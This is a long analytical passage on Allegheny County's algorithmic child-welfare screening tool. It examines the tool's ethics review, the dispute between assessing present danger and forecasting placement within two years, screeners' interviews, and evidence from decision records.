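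Another question is who has the authority to choose the aim. Legislators can require a long view. South Australia's 2017 child-safety law requires anyone assessing the likelihood of harm to consider the history of a child's care and its likely cumulative effect, although practice there remains largely focused on incidents, according to the South Australian Department of Human Services' *Cumulative Harm*. Where the law leaves room, managers can set the aim. The political scientist Michael Lipsky is best known for explaining why frontline workers resist their managers, but in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) he also accepts that their position obliges them to follow directives. Believing that only present danger matters doesn't entitle a screener to run the hotline on that basis.

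### The 2017 ethical review

Before launching the AFST, the county asked Tim Dare, a philosopher at the University of Auckland, and Eileen Gambrill, a professor of child and family studies at Berkeley, to review its ethics. In *Ethical Analysis* (Dare and Gambrill, 2017), they approved the tool subject to conditions.

Dare and Gambrill argued mainly by comparing the model with the alternatives. Somebody will screen every referral with or without a model, and screeners working unaided also make mistakes, hold biases and stigmatize families. On this argument, the model's faults count against it only if they are worse than those of existing practice or another workable alternative. Dare and Gambrill believed that such models make fewer errors than even very good professionals, and so found it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument against" using the most accurate instrument.

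An instrument's accuracy is its accuracy at predicting a particular outcome. The review never discusses whether placement was the right outcome to predict or whether two years was the right period. A model that predicts placement with fewer errors will reduce errors about whom to investigate only if likely placement is a good reason to investigate, which is disputed.

Dare and Gambrill preferred scoring families after a call to scoring every child at birth, because a call gives the agency at least some grounds for examining records without consent. This reasoning helps the county, but it also gives its critics an argument. If the call justifies the inquiry, a trivial call would seem to justify rather little inquiry, however long the family's record.

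Dare and Gambrill also considered an objection drawn from predictive policing. Police who have stopped young Black men more often will have more records on them, and a model trained on those records will recommend stopping them more. Dare and Gambrill thought the AFST was different because a high score leads to a visit intended to understand the family's situation and to help. Their approval therefore depended on the response being supportive rather than punitive and as unintrusive as possible, and on the county providing services that work and paying for them properly. They cited a World Health Organization principle that a screening program needs a treatment for the condition it looks for.

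The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017) agreed that better prediction had to lead to better services. But it also stated that the "intervention" resulting from the prediction was the investigation itself, and that the county could identify the families most in need of its programs only after investigating. The investigation itself therefore has to meet the reviewers' standard of support.

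The county's later figures give mixed evidence on this. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reported in 2019 that, under Version 1, staff accepted about 39 percent of investigated GPS referrals for services, and 45 percent of those in the highest-scoring group. About 9 percent of the investigated referrals led to the removal of at least one child within 90 days. Most of these families were therefore investigated without having a case opened for services. Some may have received help in other ways, and the county has offered more help during investigations since 2023.

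NCCPR, an advocacy group critical of child removals, disputes the common description of Dare and Gambrill's review as independent. The designers' own report lists both among the researchers whose joint proposal won the county's contract in 2014. That connection makes the review weaker as outside approval, though it doesn't make their arguments wrong.

### The case for judging the present call

A child-protection investigation is coercive because the family didn't ask for it and the official who comes to the home has the power to seek a child's removal. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that a decision needs more justification when it imposes a burden rather than offering an opportunity, when a government makes it, when the consequences are severe, and when the person affected can't go elsewhere. All of these conditions apply to a child-protection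 investigation. Coercion may also reduce the value of any help that comes with it. Deborah Schilling Wolfe, who directed a child-policy center at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Chronicle of Social Change that parents may be more open to change when they trust their caseworker.

The argument from legal mandate starts from the same concern. Rules that tie an investigation to the new allegation, as Colorado's do, limit when officials may use this power. They also give parents a specific allegation to answer. A mother accused of having no heat can show the investigator a working furnace, but she can do little about a forecast based on her jail record and her older child's time in foster care. Wang and colleagues make a related complaint about the AFST, which once gave some families wrong scores because of a technical fault. Those families could not correct errors they didn't know about.

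The model counts past reports whether or not an investigator confirmed them, because even unconfirmed reports help to predict placement. A hostile neighbor's false report can therefore add to a family's score until the county deletes it. Pennsylvania requires the county to delete an unfounded report after one year and 120 days, while a founded one stays on file for at least five years and 120 days.

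Critics also object that a forecast of removal is partly a forecast of what the agency will do. The county replies that a judge decides on placements and that lawyers represent the parents, the child and the county, which makes the outcome "reasonably independent" of the child-welfare office. This fairly answers the claim that caseworkers decide the outcome themselves. It is less convincing as a defense of predicting removal, because judges rule only on families whom the office has investigated and brought to court, so closer scrutiny of some families can still raise their scores. But the scores also track hospital visits for injuries, so they can't reflect agency habits alone. The objection is a reason to give a placement score less weight, but not a reason for screeners to ignore what might happen over the next two years, since a tool could predict injuries over the same period.

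The last argument is that agencies give workers discretion because cases differ. Lipsky studied "street-level bureaucrats", his term for teachers, police officers, social workers and others who deal with the public directly and have wide discretion over benefits and penalties. He thought this discretion would last because their work is too complicated to reduce to instructions and because the public wants officials to respond to individual circumstances. A worker must at least be open to the possibility that this client is unlike the others, whereas a score is based on what happened to other families with similar records.

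Lipsky's account doesn't show that the worker's own aim should prevail. As Chang and Brewer (2022) point out, he attributed workers' discretion to how they cope with administrative dilemmas, not to the pursuit of their own values. He also held that workers are accountable to both the agency's preferences and the client's claims. At a hotline, "the client" could mean the child or the parents, whose claims may conflict.

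### How far the critique of prediction reaches

Wang and colleagues object to "predictive optimization", their term for machine learning that predicts people's futures in order to make decisions about them. The AFST is one of their eight case studies. They identify seven recurring faults, including poor proxies, the gap between predicting an outcome and knowing what to do about it, and the limited predictability of people's lives. In their 2023 draft, they conclude that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that developers should have to justify them before anyone uses them. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they say instead that these faults cause predictive optimization to fail on its own terms.

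They acknowledge that their analysis applies less strongly when a person uses the score as one factor among several. A referral with a mid-range AFST score is such a case. The default decisions at the top and bottom of the scale are closer to what they criticize, even though supervisors can override those defaults.

Much of the critique does not settle how far ahead screening should look. Agencies looked at family histories long before they had predictive models, and they could weigh the long term without them. As an alternative to prediction, Wang and colleagues suggest categories that people set openly, as American officials did when COVID-19 vaccines were scarce. Officials gave priority to older people, who were more likely to die, and to health workers, partly in recognition of the risks they had taken. The public could understand these categories and argue about them.

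### Investigation or an offer of help

The long-horizon argument shows that some children with no urgent problem are likely to come to harm, but that alone doesn't establish that the county should investigate their families. Offering help that parents can decline needs much less justification and might do as much good.

Supervisors in the county often closed high-scoring referrals about teenagers because the allegations didn't feel like abuse or neglect to them. Hospital records suggested that the scores reflected a real risk of harm. The rate of hospital treatment for self-harm or suicide was 0.65 percent among children with the top score, compared with 0.03 percent among those with the lowest. Yet in its 2019 discussion of these referrals, the county proposed looking for ways to divert such teenagers from the child-welfare system to more suitable support. It thus accepted the forecast but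 doubted that an investigation was the right response.

Better Care Network's *Chronic Neglect* reports that neglect is more strongly associated with poverty than other kinds of maltreatment are, but it describes poverty as a contributing factor and not the cause. Wang and colleagues point out that a child may get a high score because of poverty or because of abuse. Money or housing could help if the reason is poverty, but the score doesn't show the reason.

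Supporters of investigation reply that a parent who is hurting a child can turn down an offer of help, and nobody will then see the child. This is a good reason to investigate when the caller has described possible abuse, but a much weaker one when the allegation is minor and only the family's record is worrying. The argument that families need an investigation to get services depends on how the agency has arranged those services. A county that offers help only to families it has investigated could change that rule instead of investigating more families.

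### Whether a short horizon misses chronic neglect

A screener who considers only the latest allegation will miss chronic neglect, but one who focuses on a child's present safety can still use past reports as evidence. A fifth report that a child is hungry is evidence of how that child is living now, and much of the harm in chronic neglect has already happened by the time someone calls. Screeners need the family's history to recognize this harm, but they don't need a two-year forecast. A screener focused on present safety will, however, miss families whose situation is likely to deteriorate but hasn't yet.

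Agencies do notice some families with long histories. Child Welfare Monitor's *Chronic maltreatment* (2023), a commentary that calls the problem a "blind spot", quotes a supervisor in St. Louis on "the 500 families" who came back to the agency year after year and took up most of its workers' time and most of its money. The agency plainly knew about these families, but nothing it did for them seemed to last.

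A simple rule, such as Allegheny's required visit on a fourth uninvestigated referral, can catch some of the families that screeners overlook. Parents and screeners can understand it, and it needs no model. But it is crude, because four calls from an angry former partner count as much as four from a school. It also does not protect a child whose family had one investigation that found little and then a string of new reports.

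### Three claims that need separating

Suppose the screener closes the teacher's report about the unwashed eight-year-old despite the high score. A critic might say that the screener was short-sighted, that placement is a poor proxy, or that the county has never decided what screening is for. People often treat these as one claim, although each could be true without the others.

A screener who closes a high-scoring referral isn't necessarily being short-sighted. Allegheny's 2019 account describes a culture with an "allegation-only focus" that the county was trying to change, but a screener may also have considered the family's history and concluded that another visit would achieve little. Workload can also make screeners focus on the short term without anyone intending it. In late 2017, when Allegheny's hotline was short of staff and calls were rising, screeners began sorting referrals into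 piles by how serious the allegation sounded. Some referrals in the "likely not serious" pile turned out, a week or two later, to have high scores. Lipsky would have recognized this sorting as a coping device, a shortcut workers invent when they have more cases than they can handle properly. The county responded with extra support and closer monitoring of delays, which suited the problem better than lecturing screeners about long-term risk.

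The claim about the proxy concerns the model, and someone who favors a long horizon can accept it. A county could have the model predict serious injury within two years instead of placement, which would address the proxy but leave the dispute about the horizon unresolved. It could also shorten the horizon and keep the proxy by predicting placement within 30 days.

The evidence from Allegheny for the third claim, about the agency, is fairly strong. The designers acknowledged that people disagreed about how far ahead screening should look, then built a model that suited one side. In 2017 the county's policy was that the score should never override a worker's clinical judgment about whether to investigate. Two years later, the county was considering a "stronger approach" to make decisions at both ends of the scale agree with the score more often. A screener who closed a high-scoring referral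 could have been following the 2017 policy while adding to the disagreements with the score that the stronger approach was meant to reduce.

Lipsky thought public agencies often have unclear goals because legislators pass their unresolved conflicts down to administrators, who pass them on to the front line. He warned against assuming that clearer goals are always better, since an agency may achieve clarity by abandoning part of its mission. He also noticed that managers can settle a goal without announcing it, through what they choose to check. Under President Nixon, federal auditors counted welfare offices' mistakes in accepting applicants but not their mistakes in turning people away, which gave workers a reason to be strict. Allegheny's first protocol was similarly lopsided, since supervisors had to document a decision to close one of the highest-scoring referrals but not a decision to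 investigate one of the lowest-scoring.

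## What Allegheny screeners and supervisors say

Managers, designers and scholars have made most of the public arguments about what screening is for. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed the Allegheny hotline staff who do the screening, about five years after the county introduced the AFST. Most of the researchers worked at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The county let them into its offices, and they did the analysis independently.

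### Watching and interviewing the hotline staff

The team visited the hotline twice within two weeks and spent about 37.5 hours with nine call screeners and four supervisors. They used a method called contextual inquiry, in which a researcher sits beside a worker and asks about each step of the job. The workers thought aloud as they searched records, ran the tool and made decisions. The researchers asked questions only when nobody was on the phone.

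The researchers watched the screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation using the tool. They also watched two of the supervisors for an hour and a half, during which the two made 14 decisions with the tool, or about one every six minutes. The researchers interviewed all 13 workers, and the interviews with the 12 who agreed to be recorded averaged 47 minutes.

The researchers had about 9.5 hours of transcribed audio and 92 pages of notes. Two or three of them went through each worker's material and attached short labels, called codes, to whatever seemed notable. After settling their disagreements, they grouped the resulting 1,529 codes into 380 themes, then combined those into 71, then 14, and finally four. The four were what workers know that isn't available to the model, what they believe about the tool, the pressures they feel from the organization, and the difference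 between the tool's target and their own aims.

The interview plan had no section on the tool's target, so the workers themselves probably raised much of what the researchers grouped under the last theme. The large number of codes reflects how finely the team divided the material. It doesn't measure how many workers held a given view, and the paper gives no count for most views.

### Present safety and the two-year forecast

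Supervisors and screeners both said they decide based on evidence of immediate danger to the child. One supervisor said that whether to accept or override a high score depended entirely on the caller's allegations and any safety concerns about the younger children in the house. Several workers therefore saw little connection between a two-year forecast of removal and the decision they had to make. One screener said the forecast sometimes did not feel "super relevant" and had very little to do with immediate safety.

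Some workers objected to screening on long-term predictions at all because they thought it conflicted with their role. A more accurate forecast would not have changed their minds. Others were willing to consider long-term risk alongside immediate danger but did not know how the county expected them to do it.

Their confusion is easy to understand. A screener who heard nothing alarming in a call and then saw a score of 16 got no recommendation with it. The score could be a reason to reread the family's records, to send someone for a field screen, or to recommend an investigation that the allegation alone would not justify. Clearer instructions would help workers who want to use the forecast and can't see how, but would do little for those who think it has no place in the decision.

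One supervisor worried that screeners might see a high score as a sign of immediate danger. The screeners the researchers met showed some awareness that the tool used "risk" in a different sense, so they did not object simply because they didn't know what it predicted.

The two most pointed criticisms of the target came from a single screener, whom the researchers call C6. C6 felt that the agency's involvement was bound to raise the risk of removal within two years, because "we're the only ones that can remove the children." The agency does help produce the event that the score predicts, but its involvement doesn't always raise the risk, since an investigation can also help a family stay together.

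*Can an Algorithm Tell When Kids Are in Danger?* (Hurley, 2018), a New York Times Magazine article, follows a referral that shows how hard it can be to tell whether a high score was right. In late 2016, a preschool teacher called to report that a three-year-old had described a man bleeding and shaking on the floor at home. The mother's boyfriend had died there of an overdose. The county's records held allegations going back to 2008, none substantiated. By Hurley's account, the new report fell short of the legal minimum for an investigation. But a skeptical screener and his supervisor screened the referral in because of its score of 19.

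The caseworker who visited found little furniture and no beds, but there was food in the refrigerator, and all three children said they had no worries about their mother's care. The caseworker could not reach the mother for the next two months. Then the treatment center reported that she had failed her last three drug tests, and the agency got a court's authorization and removed the children.

The score was correct by its own target, because the children entered care well within two years. But the score had also prompted the investigation that led to their removal. If the screener had closed the referral, nobody at the agency would have called the treatment center, and the children might have stayed at home until someone made another report. The mother's drug use was real, and the removal may well have been justified, but it isn't independent proof that the score identified the right family,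 which is the problem C6 described.

C6 also criticized the tool for flagging the wrong families. The county had always described it as a way to find families who might slip through the cracks, but C6 saw it repeatedly sending investigators to families the agency already knew, who were, in C6's words, "tripping on every single crack."

The repeatedly reported families that first worried the county are also well known to the agency through its files, but investigators may never have visited them. A long record can produce a high score both for these families and for those investigated after every call. The score may lead to the first proper look at the children in an unvisited family, but for a family already investigated many times, it leads to one more visit of a kind that has failed to change much. C6's complaint is fair when it concerns the families already investigated, but a screener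 cannot identify them from the score alone.

Kawakami and colleagues also report that workers disliked the use of re-referral as a stand-in for harm. The county dropped the re-referral model in December 2018, well before the interviews, so some of this dislike may date from the first version of the tool.

### Whether the problem is trust

Erin Dalton, one of the county's leaders, explained the screeners' resistance differently. "They call it clinical decision-making. I call it someone's opinion," she told Hurley. She described a "dug-in culture" in which screeners wanted to focus on the immediate allegation rather than a child's risk a year or two later. She said it was a process to get them to trust that the score was "telling them something real." Hurley also reported that the county was retooling the algorithm and would give screeners and supervisors less discretion to override it.

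Dalton made two claims, one about what screeners pay attention to and one about why. The interviews confirm the first, because screeners said they focused on the immediate allegation.

The interviews also give some support to her explanation. Many workers distrusted the score. A supervisor had seen one drop from 14 to 7 on a rerun with no apparent change in the family's information, and some staff had come to see the tool as erratic. One screener said that using the tool without knowing what went into it was like religious faith. Another said they would pay more attention to the score if they knew how the tool arrived at it. Better information and a more stable tool might well have led workers like these to use the score more.

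In the Allegheny office, how much workers trusted the score was a poor guide to whether they would follow it. Some rejected long-term prediction as a basis for screening. A screener could believe that the score forecasts removal perfectly and still think that the hotline should act only on present danger. Others accepted the forecast in principle but lacked a way to apply it. Some also followed scores they did not trust because they felt pressured to.

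The study shows that distrust was not the whole explanation. It can't show that the dispute over aims mattered more, because the researchers don't say how many of the 13 workers held each position.

The county still treats the matter mainly as one of trust and knowledge. In its April 2024 review of research, Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) reports that the screeners in the study did not know how the tool calculated its scores, felt pressured to follow it and thought their feedback mattered little, and concludes that these experiences undermined their trust. The review omits their disagreement with the two-year target, one of the study's four main themes. Its planned improvements begin with training and feedback, which are remedies for distrust and confusion. They also include possibly showing several scores for different outcomes. This could partly address the screeners'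 objection to the target, although the county presents it as a way to improve people's understanding of risk.

### Knowledge of the family

Target mismatch was only one of many reasons workers gave for setting a score aside. One way to distinguish it from the others is to ask whether a worker would still have disagreed with the score if they had also been trying to predict removal within two years.

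In one referral, a screener thought the score was high mainly because the tool had counted the child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Staff overrode the score. Someone trying to predict removal would probably have discounted the father's record too, so this was a disagreement about the facts. The same is true of a referral that scored low although the caller had described worrying details about a relative visiting the child. The model had no information about the visitor, and staff screened the referral in.

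The researchers also watched a screener consider a parent who had a criminal history but a clean record for the past ten years. Other details suggested that the parent had started a new life, and the screener decided that the old offenses had no bearing on the child. The screener judged whether a known risk factor still mattered in this family, which the model cannot do.

Workers used the term "retaliation reports" for calls that separated parents make about each other during a custody fight. They thought that enough of these calls would push any family's score to the top. A screener may learn little from them about either the danger to the child this week or the chance of removal, so a screener who suspects retaliation has reason to doubt the score as a guide to either.

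The disagreement over truancy cases came closest to being purely about aims. A supervisor said a score was easy to recognize as wrong when the only allegation was that a teenager was missing school, because truancy does not put a 15- or 16-year-old at high risk. That is a reasonable view of the teenager's immediate safety, but a truant 16-year-old with a history of juvenile probation and mental-health treatment may be quite likely to enter care within two years, so the score may have been right about placement. Staff complaints about inaccurate scores may often reflect this kind of difference, so a survey that counts them will mix disagreements about aims with real mistakes.

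### Guesses about how the score works

The county told its staff little about the model because it feared they would adjust what they entered to get the score they wanted. Staff tried to work out for themselves how it scored families. Screeners placed informal bets on what a family would score, and workers ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see how the score changed. The guessing goes back to the tool's first months, when the writer Virginia Eubanks and an intake screener competed to guess the scores of two families, as she recounts in an excerpt published by the Social Science Research Council.

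Workers' guesses about how the score was calculated were often right. They believed that more past referrals raised the score, which matched the designers' published weights. They also believed that more people on a report raised it. This was true for parents and alleged perpetrators, but more children lowered it. One screener told the researchers that the allegation had no effect, then added allegations of neglect and a caregiver's drug use to a truancy case and reran it, and the score rose.

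These beliefs influenced how workers handled the difference between their aims and the tool's. A screener who attributes a high score to old referrals or a large family will see it as a summary of the past and feel free to ignore it when the family's current situation looks calm. One screener expected that a niece, who had three children by three fathers and was "really a good mother," would get a high score if anyone ever reported her. The tool showed only a number, so the screener could not check whether the score reflected something more worrying.

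Workers' guesses about the tool could also affect the records. One worker correctly believed that the type of allegation affected the score, and avoided entering too many allegations when they might raise it unfairly. The county's secrecy about the tool was meant to prevent this kind of adjustment.

### Pressure to agree with the score

Supervisors have to justify overrides in writing. Workers had also attended or heard about monthly meetings where the county's analysts discussed how often staff overrode the default. Nobody told workers what rate was acceptable, but they felt that in some months they had exceeded an unspoken limit.

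One worker, apparently a supervisor, described what happens when a referral arrives with a high-risk notice but only a minor allegation and no present safety concern. The screener asks whether they really have to send it for investigation. The supervisor talks it through with them, aware that the analysts are watching and that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool." Some staff said they sometimes followed the tool against their own judgment.

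Workers also found the written justifications tedious and doubted that anyone used them. The replies they did get often explained why the score had been right. Some had stopped sending comments. They said they discussed the tool's behavior less than they used to and believed they now disagreed with it less often.

This makes it harder to judge the tool by how often staff agree with it. Agreement could rise because screeners have come to value the two-year forecast or because they are tired of writing explanations, and the decision on file would be the same either way. The workers were describing their impressions, and the county maintains that they always have discretion. But Hurley had reported a plan to reduce that discretion, so their impressions had some basis.

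Caseworkers had also put pressure on one supervisor by complaining about having to investigate referrals that the supervisor had accepted only because of the high-risk notice. The supervisor could not easily explain these decisions, because caseworkers never see the score. During the observations, the same supervisor closed a referral with a score of 13, reasoning that it was better not to burden the caseworkers. The decision was partly about workload, which is not part of either the score or a strict focus on safety.

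A screener whom the researchers call C1 said that the score had never caused them to change a recommendation. But while the researchers were watching, C1 decided to screen a referral out, saw a high score and changed the recommendation to screen in, explaining, "I have to recommend it." The score was below the range that triggers the default, so no rule required the change.

C1 may have forgotten earlier occasions, or may have seen following a high score as obeying a rule rather than being influenced. Either way, the score changed what C1 recommended, with no sign that C1 had come to share the tool's two-year aim.

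### Where workers found the score useful

All four supervisors and four of the nine screeners said the score helped them when they were unsure. One supervisor gave the example of a referral that seemed "iffy" until a high score settled the matter. Another found the score useful for reports about physical discipline, where the line between punishment and abuse is often unclear.

C6 was among them, despite objecting to the target. C6 mentioned reports of a dirty house, where a screener may be reacting to a different way of living rather than to danger. In such cases C6 gave the score more weight, as a check on personal bias. Another screener said supervisors' choices used to be surprising and thought decisions had become a little more consistent since the tool arrived.

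Using the score to settle doubtful referrals makes sense even for someone who cares only about harm. It is more worrying when screeners rely on the score because they are short of time. One screener said they usually followed it more when in a hurry, which is also when a screener is least likely to notice that the tool has counted an absent father.

Workers found middle scores, from about 10 to 14, the least helpful. They could not tell what had produced these scores and generally ignored them. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit, based on transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The Allegheny staff saw the middle scores as a missed opportunity, because they most wanted help when a referral was uncertain and its score was in this range. They asked for an explanation alongside the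 score.

### The Hornby Zeller evaluation

The county already had evidence of these difficulties from the tool's first year. It had hired Hornby Zeller Associates, a consulting firm, to evaluate the rollout, and it published the firm's January 2018 report in its collected papers on the tool. The report is also available separately as the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2019).

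The firm interviewed 23 staff in July 2016, just before the launch, and another dozen people inside and outside the department four months after it. It surveyed the call screeners in September 2016, when 16 of the 21 replied, and again in early 2017, when 18 did. The launch changed the screeners' job from gathering information for a supervisor, who made the decision, to rating risk and safety, running the tool and making their own recommendation.

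The full results of the second survey, published by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, show a wide gap between understanding the tool and believing in it.

| Statement in the early 2017 survey | Screeners who agreed, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| I understand what the score predicts | 17 |
| I understand how the score should inform decisions | 17 |
| I understand the data behind the score | 16 |
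| I am confident in the research behind the tool | 11 |
| I am confident that the tool accurately assesses the risk of placement or re-referral | 9 |

The last row is the best evidence for Dalton's explanation, because half the screeners would not endorse a statement about the tool's accuracy at its own task. Their comments suggest that the two problems overlapped even here. One explained the lack of confidence by saying that the tool could not account for a family that was improving with the help of services, which is a criticism of the forecast. Another wrote that the score often had nothing to do with "the situation at hand," which is closer to a complaint about the target.

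Hornby Zeller did not ask whether removal within two years was the right thing to predict. A screener who understood that target but thought it irrelevant could have agreed with the first three statements. But one interviewee in the department said that the score was not about the current allegations, and that this "needs to be said often because people forget." Another said that risk in the tool meant a future report or placement, while staff were used to thinking of it as imminent danger of serious harm. The firm conducted these interviews about a year before Hurley's article appeared, so the county's own evaluation had already recorded the difference in aims when Dalton spoke of trust.

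In the early 2017 survey, nearly all screeners said they knew how the score should inform their decisions. But Kawakami and colleagues later interviewed workers who knew little about how the tool worked, and some who did not see how to apply it. The staff had partly changed by then. Five of the nine screeners in the later study had used the AFST for as long as they had held the job, so most of the nine had probably missed the launch training, and in 2024 the county was still planning a training module for new staff. The questions also differed, and it is easier to say in a survey that one understands a score than to explain to a researcher how one would use it.

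Hornby Zeller's figures also suggest that many screeners did not rely heavily on the score. In the second survey, seven of the 18 said they always or mostly used it to inform their recommendations, apart from mandatory referrals. Six used it sometimes, and five rarely or never. Three who did not use it said they had already made up their minds before running it. The procedure more or less encourages this, since the ratings come before the score.

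The firm recommended getting more "buy-in" from users. Its example of a benchmark was for 85 percent of screeners to report using the tool always or almost always by the end of March 2018. A target like that would have measured how often staff consulted the score without measuring its effect on their decisions. It would also have given screeners who thought the score was irrelevant a reason to say otherwise.

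### Two other county agencies

Staff elsewhere have raised similar objections. In *Implementing Algorithmic Decision-Making Tools in Child Welfare Systems*, Gibbs, Loper and colleagues (2024) studied two county agencies that were introducing algorithmic screening tools. They found that how useful workers thought a tool was depended on how the agency had introduced it, how complex it was, what policy required, how staff communicated and what role the worker held.

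Several of the same researchers had presented what appears to be the same study at a conference the year before. *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies* (Farley, Loper and colleagues, 2023) describes 26 interviews with caseworkers, supervisors and leaders, and seven observations of the tool in use. The researchers then took their first findings back to 39 people in 11 focus groups, which gave staff a chance to correct them. The groups also included people who had developed or evaluated the tools.

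In these agencies, a team made the decision. A supervisor looked up the score, and the team compared it with the allegation and the family's history, then reached a conclusion that might not match the prediction. Staff, particularly supervisors, valued the score as additional information and as a form of accountability. But they said it did not fit well with the content of referrals or with what the law required them to decide. Other obstacles included technical trouble and a limited understanding of how the tool worked.

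The Allegheny workers mostly said that they were assessing the present while the tool predicted the next two years. Staff in the two-county study said that the tool gave a forecast while they had to apply a legal test. The legal objection is harder to attribute to habit or culture, because a worker who ignores a statutory requirement is making a mistake even if the forecast is good. One of the AFST's designers has since accepted part of this objection. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) acknowledge that a similar model's predictions do not fully match the legal standard for screening, because the model uses no facts from the current referral.

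Both studies also found differences between roles. In Allegheny, every supervisor used the score to settle doubtful referrals, but fewer than half of the screeners did. Supervisors answer for other people's decisions and usually have not spoken to the caller, so a summary of the family's records may be more useful to them. They may also have more reason to praise a tool their managers support.

### What a small staff's own accounts can show

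The interviews are good evidence that the disagreement over aims exists and that workers can explain it. People generally know what they are trying to do at work better than they know what influenced them on a given day. There is little reason to doubt screeners who say, while working through real referrals, that they are judging immediate safety. A few may have been thinking of the caseload but called a referral safe because that is the accepted way to justify closing it. The supervisor who closed the referral with a 13 was open about considering the caseload.

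Their accounts of the score's influence deserve less confidence, as C1 showed. Workers can also overstate that influence. For *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow (2021) interviewed 13 practitioners in children's services about three decision tools in the United States and Britain. Nine said they were willing to reconsider a decision because of the tool's output. But staff at two of the four sites were not yet using the tool routinely, so they were partly predicting their own behavior, and it is easy to say in an interview that one would keep an open mind.

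The samples are also too small for precise comparisons. Hornby Zeller reported that the share of screeners who expected the tool to have no impact on their practice fell from 50 to 44 percent between its two surveys. Eight screeners gave that answer both times, and the share fell only because more people responded to the second survey. Kawakami and colleagues saw screeners make seven recommendations using the tool, with one change of mind, which is too few to estimate how often the score changes a decision. The 13 workers also shared an open office, where they puzzled over odd scores together, so some views that several of them expressed may have started with one persuasive colleague.

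None of these researchers followed the families afterwards, so the interviews can't show whether a screener was right that a child with a score of 19 was safe, even if the screener sincerely believed it.

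## What Allegheny's decision records show

Kawakami and colleagues watched a few dozen calls and decisions, but the county's files cover tens of thousands. Researchers can use these files to see whether screeners decided differently after August 2016 and how often they followed the score. To judge whether the decisions were good, researchers also need a recorded event that marks each one as right or wrong. The easiest events to find are placement and re-referral, which the tool was built to predict. Researchers who rely on them are judging screeners by the tool's goal, even if the screeners were trying to work out whether a child was safe that week.

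Two hypothetical referrals show how much the choice of outcome measure matters. In the first, a school reports truancy and the screener closes the referral. Nobody calls again, but 14 months later the mother goes to jail and the child enters foster care. In the second, a neighbor reports a toddler alone at home. An investigator confirms the allegation, finds a grandmother who can babysit and closes the case, and the agency never hears of the family again.

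| Yardstick | Closing the truancy report | Investigating the toddler's home |
|---|---|---|
| Placement within two years | Wrong | Wrong |
| Placement within six months | Right | Wrong |
| New report within 60 days | Right | Wrong |
| Investigator accepts the family for services | No verdict | Wrong |
| Investigator confirms the allegation | No verdict | Right |
| Danger in the week of the call | Right, as far as anyone knows | Right |

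Studies of Allegheny have used each of the first five yardsticks, alone or in combination. The county has no record of the sixth.

### Decisions before and after the launch

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared decisions from January 2015 to July 2016 with those from August 2016 to December 2017. They left out referrals that the law required the county to investigate and families already under investigation. Chouldechova had earlier written a case study of the tool with its designers.

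Staff screened in about 45 percent of referrals both before and after the launch, probably because the county investigates as many families as its staff can handle. But they chose different families after the launch. The screen-in rate rose from 58 to 71 percent among referrals that belonged in the "mandatory" group, with a placement score of 18 or more, and fell among those with low and moderate scores.

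Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied the question again in 2022, in a longer paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They used a regression that accounted for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. In this analysis, the screen-in rate for the highest-risk group rose from 65 to 77 percent, while the rate for all other referrals fell from 61 to 49 percent. They found no similar change between 2015 and the first half of 2016, so a gradual trend is an unlikely explanation.

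The two papers report different levels of screening for the same hotline over the same months, but they agree closely on the size of the shift in the highest-risk group, which was 12 or 13 percentage points. This is the firmest finding in the records, partly because it doesn't depend on a standard for judging decisions. It shows that the tool and its rules changed which families received a visit. Whether the change was an improvement depends on whether likely placement is a good reason to visit.

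### When the screen showed the wrong score

During this period, a fault in the tool caused some database queries to return zero instead of the correct number, so the model could score a parent with a long record as if the record were short. The researchers distinguish the shown score, which appeared on the screen, from the assessed score, which the model would have given with the correct inputs. The two were usually equal or close. Screeners did not know about the fault, but they could still open the original records, where the entries were correct.

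Deliberately showing wrong scores at a real hotline would be unethical, so the accident gave the researchers a rare test. They first judged screeners against the assessed score, so a screener did well by moving away from a wrong score toward the right one.

Screeners often screened in referrals whose displayed score was too low. Among referrals that showed a score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the others. Some referrals should have carried the mandatory notice but showed a placement score more than 12 points too low. Screeners screened these in about as often as referrals that did carry the notice.

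Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They sent 66 percent of all referrals that displayed the mandatory notice for investigation, and 57 percent of those that displayed it by mistake. The follow-up paper had only 41 referrals with a mistaken notice. Screeners seemed more likely to send these for investigation than similar referrals without a notice, and investigators seemed less likely to find that the family needed services. Staff may have deferred too much to the notice, but the sample is too small to be sure.

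The second measure was whether the investigator accepted the family for services. Among investigated referrals with a shown score of 11 to 15, investigators accepted more than half of those whose shown score was too low and 15 percent of the rest. Across all investigated referrals, the share accepted rose from 18 percent before the launch to 21 percent after it.

Acceptance for services is closer to what screeners are trying to judge than placement within two years. An investigator who has seen the home decides whether to accept the family, usually within two months and without knowing the score. But a family can need continuing help when nobody in it is in danger. Investigators also read the same family history as screeners. If both give weight to a long record, they will agree with each other and with the corrected score, whether or not the child was unsafe that week. This measure also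 can't be used to assess closed referrals, because nobody investigated them.

Another complication is that the errors were not random. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the size of an error from other features of the referral. A query that wrongly returns zero changes the inputs only for a family with something on record, so families with scores that were too low may have been in more trouble than other families with the same assessed score. The regression supports this. At the same assessed score, the odds of a screen-in were about 1.7 times as high for referrals whose shown score was too low as for those whose shown score was correct. Once investigated, these families had about 2.8 times the odds of receiving services or having an old case reopened.

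Besides undoing a computer error, screeners were therefore picking up something that even the corrected score did not fully reflect, and investigators later reacted to it too. It may have been the caller's account, or details in the records that the model captures only crudely.

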